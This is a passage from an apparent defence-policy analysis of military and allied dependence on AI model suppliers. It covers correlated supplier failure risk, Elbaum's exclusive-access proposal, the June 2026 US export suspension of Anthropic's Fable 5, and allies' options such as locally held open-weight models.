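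Gemini was available nearly nine months before the other two models. By mid-August, before those models arrived, users had created 100,000 custom AI agents, which are small programs that use a model to carry out a repeated task, so the agents presumably all relied on Gemini. If adapting and checking each one for another model took an hour, the whole job would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people a full year. Many of the agents are probably not worth moving, but a unit should find out which ones it depends on and try those on a second model now.

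The three models on GenAI.mil are cleared only for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. A headquarters whose secret planning system depends on a single model therefore could not switch to them. A planner should count suppliers separately for each network, and include only those whose models staff could start using on that network within days.

### Why two suppliers can fail together

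Adding suppliers helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a ministry has a 10% chance of losing each of two suppliers in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Now suppose that half of each supplier's risk comes from a cause they share. There is a 5% chance that this cause strikes and removes both. If it doesn't, each supplier has a further chance q of failing alone. To keep each supplier's total risk at 10%, q must satisfy:

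0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.053

chance of losing both = 0.05 + 0.95 × q² ≈ 0.053

The answer is about 5%, five times the independent figure. The same method gives the risk for other numbers of suppliers.

| Suppliers | Chance of losing all in a year, if independent | Chance if half the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

A ministry with two suppliers that share a risk would have about a 24% chance of losing both at once within five years, compared with 5% if their failures were independent. Adding a third supplier that shares the risk makes almost no difference, because the ministry would lose it for the same reason.

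The ministry would do better to spend the money on a backup that the shared cause wouldn't affect. If it kept an open-weight model on its own servers, and that backup had an independent 10% chance of failure, the chance of losing all three would fall to about 0.5%. The backup would be weaker than the main models, so it would help only with tasks it can do.

Several real causes could affect more than one supplier:

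- **Government orders.** In late June 2026 US government action was limiting access to both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A foreign ministry with contracts with both companies could have found itself without the newest model from either.
- **Cloud services.** Two developers may rent space from the same cloud company. The reverse mistake is to buy one model through two cloud companies and count it as two suppliers. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, customers of several major cloud platforms lost it together, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, an analysis by two academics at the University of Surrey.
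- **Chips and power.** Leading AI companies rely heavily on chips made in Taiwan. A blockade wouldn't stop the chips already in use, but it would gradually make capacity scarcer for everyone. CNAS warns that the department already competes with the rest of the American economy for chips, electricity and data centre space.
- **Policy disputes.** Anthropic objected to two military uses of Claude. If the staff of two developers objected to the same operation, the department could end up in a dispute with both.

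Nobody can measure precisely how much of the risk is shared, and the 50% in the example is a guess. But a planner can list each supplier's chip maker, cloud company, contract limits and home government. Anything listed for every supplier is a shared source of risk, and the next hedge should avoid it.

### Elbaum's plan for liaisons and early access

Using several suppliers can protect the department from losing access to a model, but it doesn't give the department an advantage over an adversary who can copy the same models soon after release. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Sebastian Elbaum (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, attributes much of China's AI progress to distillation. He proposes a four-step plan to give the US military new models before anyone can distil them.

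1. The department's chief AI office places liaisons inside the leading developers, where they follow new capabilities months before release.
2. When a liaison sees a large advance, the department negotiates a period of exclusive access.
3. The National Security Council, which advises the president, issues a "strategic overmatch" designation to give the delay legal cover.
4. The government pays the developer an "overmatch premium" for the revenue it loses.

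The department would use the time to train the model further on fresh data from the field and to build the model into military systems. Automatic tests would block any update that broke something the model could already do.

Elbaum presents the early government access in Executive Order 14409 as a precedent for an exclusive military period. But the order also lets trusted partners outside government get a model early, and an exclusive period would make them wait.

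It would also be expensive. If a new model would earn its developer an extra $500 million a month, a three-month delay would cost $1.5 billion, more than seven times the $200 million ceiling on each of the department's 2025 agreements with developers. Elbaum accepts that developers could also lose market position and staff to rivals that didn't have to wait. These losses are hard to estimate, and a developer would have an incentive to overstate them.

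Other users would get no premium. A hospital or software company that could have used the model to find and fix its security flaws would have to wait, while remaining exposed to attackers with older models. Allied forces would presumably wait too, unless the US government chose to include them.

The period would be exclusive only if no competitor released an equally good model during it. The leading American developers are close enough in capability that one of them often could, so the department might have to pay several companies at once. A Chinese developer might also make the same advance without copying anyone, and paying a premium would not prevent that.

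Elbaum acknowledges that an adversary could send a new model hundreds of thousands of questions within days of its release. But Elbaum argues that because developers release new models every four to six months, the United States would have its next one by the time the adversary had copied the last. This works only if the military uses each model almost as soon as it arrives, and the military's record is mixed. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and the department on the same day in May 2026, but ChatGPT took nearly nine months to reach GenAI.mil after officials said it would follow soon. With a delay that long, a three-month head start would end before most of the forces had the model.

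The liaisons are the better part of the plan, and the department could try them without the exclusive period. Placing a few people at each developer would cost very little compared with $1.5 billion, and they could tell planners about unreleased models that no public test covers. Companies would need to trust them with trade secrets, so a liaison shouldn't move between competitors or have a say in the companies' contracts. Developers may still hesitate to share information, because a report of a dangerous capability could lead the government to restrict the model.

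### How the June suspension worked

Foreign governments had reason to worry about restrictions on foreign access after 12 June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, though its older models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including foreign nationals employed by Anthropic. The company described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

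The order was a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence for any transfer of the models to a foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

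Both grounds can be challenged. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The letter also covered every foreign person, although the military intelligence rule is tied to particular countries. An American company with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

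The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day, 19 days after most users had lost it.

A staff officer who used Fable 5 to summarise documents could have switched to an older Claude model, since the order didn't cover those. Losing access could have been serious for a team defending a network during an attack. Woodward and Rogoyski note that government users in allied countries had no warning and no claim under their contracts. They also report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

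### What allied states can do

Only the United States and China have developers at the frontier, so most allies can't completely avoid foreign models, but they can choose which kind of dependence to accept.

An ally can seek guaranteed access by asking for notice before any suspension, an exemption for its armed forces, or a copy of the model on its own soil. A promise from the developer alone isn't enough, because the developer has to obey American law. The US government would have to make the promise, and it may want something in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with Washington. A later administration could also break the promise. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it,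 and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

Holding a copy of the model protects an ally better than a promise of notice before access is withdrawn. If the weights are on the ally's own computers, an export order can stop updates but can't remove the model. Washington and the developer are likely to resist handing over the weights because they couldn't withdraw the model if a spy stole it or the ally used it in ways they oppose.

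**Open-weight models can run locally.** No government can switch off a copy that an ally already holds. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national infrastructure for running such models would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Storing the weights costs far less than running the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. They would fit on a few ordinary hard drives, but would fill the memory of 70 Nvidia H100 chips. Compressing them to half a byte each would reduce that to 18 chips, usually with some loss of quality.

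The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an ally that uses them has to check them for hidden weaknesses. They are also months behind the best closed models. An ally may lose access to future Chinese models, because the Chinese government could restrict its developers' releases and the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. A group of technology companies including Microsoft and Nvidia publicly defended open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. An ally should download and store the weights it may need while it lawfully can, and keep the staff and servers to run them.

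An ally's domestic AI developers are subject to its own laws, but almost no state can build models that match the most advanced ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion each by 2027, and that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion. These developers would still need foreign chips. About 70% of the national AI projects in a CNAS index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

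Matching an older model is much cheaper than building a leading one. Better methods alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes $1 billion of compute to train today would take about $125 million in two years. Such a model could be good enough for logistics or translation, but an ally that relied on it for cyber defence would face attackers with newer models. Adapting an existing open-weight model to a national language or a military task costs only a few million dollars, so most smaller states should start there.

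Allies can also share the work, as Germany plans to do with Ukraine's Delta battle system. The agreement would make Germany less dependent on American software for tracking a battle, though it wouldn't provide a frontier model. It would also make Germany dependent on Kyiv, since Germany may struggle to retrain Delta's image recognition without Ukraine's combat data. Germany should use the remaining talks to secure the right to keep running and modifying its installed version if the partnership ends.

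| Option | Would it survive an American export order? | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of access | Only if Washington keeps its word | Political concessions | A later government can withdraw it |
| Open-weight model on national servers | Yes, for copies already held | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Usually months behind; future releases uncertain |
| National frontier developer | The existing model would, but chip supplies might not | Over $1 billion for a single training run by 2027 | Costs rise every year |
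| National adaptation of an open-weight model | Yes, for copies already held | A few million dollars per model, plus servers | Limited by the original model |

For a medium-sized ally, the best combination is probably an American model for most work and a tested open-weight model for the few tasks that can't stop. It is worthwhile to negotiate for notice before access is cut off, but the ally shouldn't count on getting it. The ally can test the backup by cutting off the American model for a day, without warning the staff, and recording which tasks fail. A missing morning report from the air defence headquarters would be a nuisance, but if the headquarters can't tell which of its networks are under attack, the ministry needs a better backup before the next export order interrupts access.
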